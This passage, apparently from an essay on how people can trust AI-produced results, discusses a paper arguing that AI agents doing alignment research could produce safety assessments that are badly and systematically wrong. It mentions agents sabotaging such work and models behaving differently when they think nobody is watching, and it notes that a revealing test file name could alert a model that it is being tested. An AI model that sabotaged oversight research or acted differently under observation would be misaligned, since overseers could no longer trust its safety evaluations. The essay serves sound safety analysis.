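The hardest results to check may be claims that a new AI system is safe. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider a plan in which AI agents do the research needed to make their more capable successors safe. They argue that the plan could go badly wrong even if the agents are not secretly trying to sabotage the work.

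Some of the work, such as proving a theorem or writing code for an experiment, has clear standards. But researchers can't safely give a powerful system the chance to cause a disaster to see whether it will. They have to test it in other ways and judge what the results imply, and their judgement may be systematically wrong. If developers train agents to produce research that people approve of, the mistakes that remain will tend to be the ones people don't notice.

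Agents may also make mistakes that no human colleague would. In one example, an agent names a file "scheming_test.py" when testing whether a model behaves differently if it thinks nobody is watching. The name could reveal to the model that it is being tested. A reviewer who checked only the experiment's logic and statistics would miss this mistake.

Combining many studies may not solve the problem, because studies designed by the same AI model may share a mistake, much as two proof checkers can share a fault in copied code. Bowkis and colleagues think this could make a safety assessment badly wrong even if no individual study contained an error.

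In most sciences, experiments eventually expose bad judgement. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, and gave up the idea after experiments and a better theory. But a developer who wrongly decides that a powerful AI system is safe may not get a chance to correct the mistake.

This is a strong objection to relying on tests alone, but it also counts against relying on human understanding alone. Physicists who believed in the aether thought they understood light. People who think they understand an AI system's safety research could be wrong in the same way, so they need to check their understanding with tests that they also understand.

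### How much people need to understand

Checking alone is enough when people can specify in advance everything they need from a result and a checker can test all of it. One example is a proof, when experts have vetted the statement being proved and people only want to know whether it is true. Another is a redesigned circuit that must give the same outputs as the old one within fixed limits on space and power. People may still want to understand such results, but they can use them safely without doing so.

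For many other results, the check is reliable but the list of requirements may be incomplete. People need to understand the specification and the purpose of the result, but not necessarily how it works. A user of the sorting routine has to know that the order of the Smiths matters, and a mathematician has to notice if checked code proves a different theorem from the one in the paper. If mistakes do little harm and are easy to reverse, people can also learn about missing requirements from experience. Google could have withdrawn its scheduling rule if the rule had wasted capacity, and an engineer can replace a faulty filter.

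People need to understand the result itself when they will rely on it in untested conditions and a failure could do serious harm before anyone can correct it. Examples include a forecast of a storm stronger than any in a model's training data and a method for making a more powerful AI system safe. A good record is weak evidence in such cases, because KataGo had an excellent record before anyone thought of attacking it with rings. To judge whether a method will keep working, people have to know what its success depends on and whether that will still be true. If nobody knows, they can limit its use to conditions like those they have tested, or not use it.
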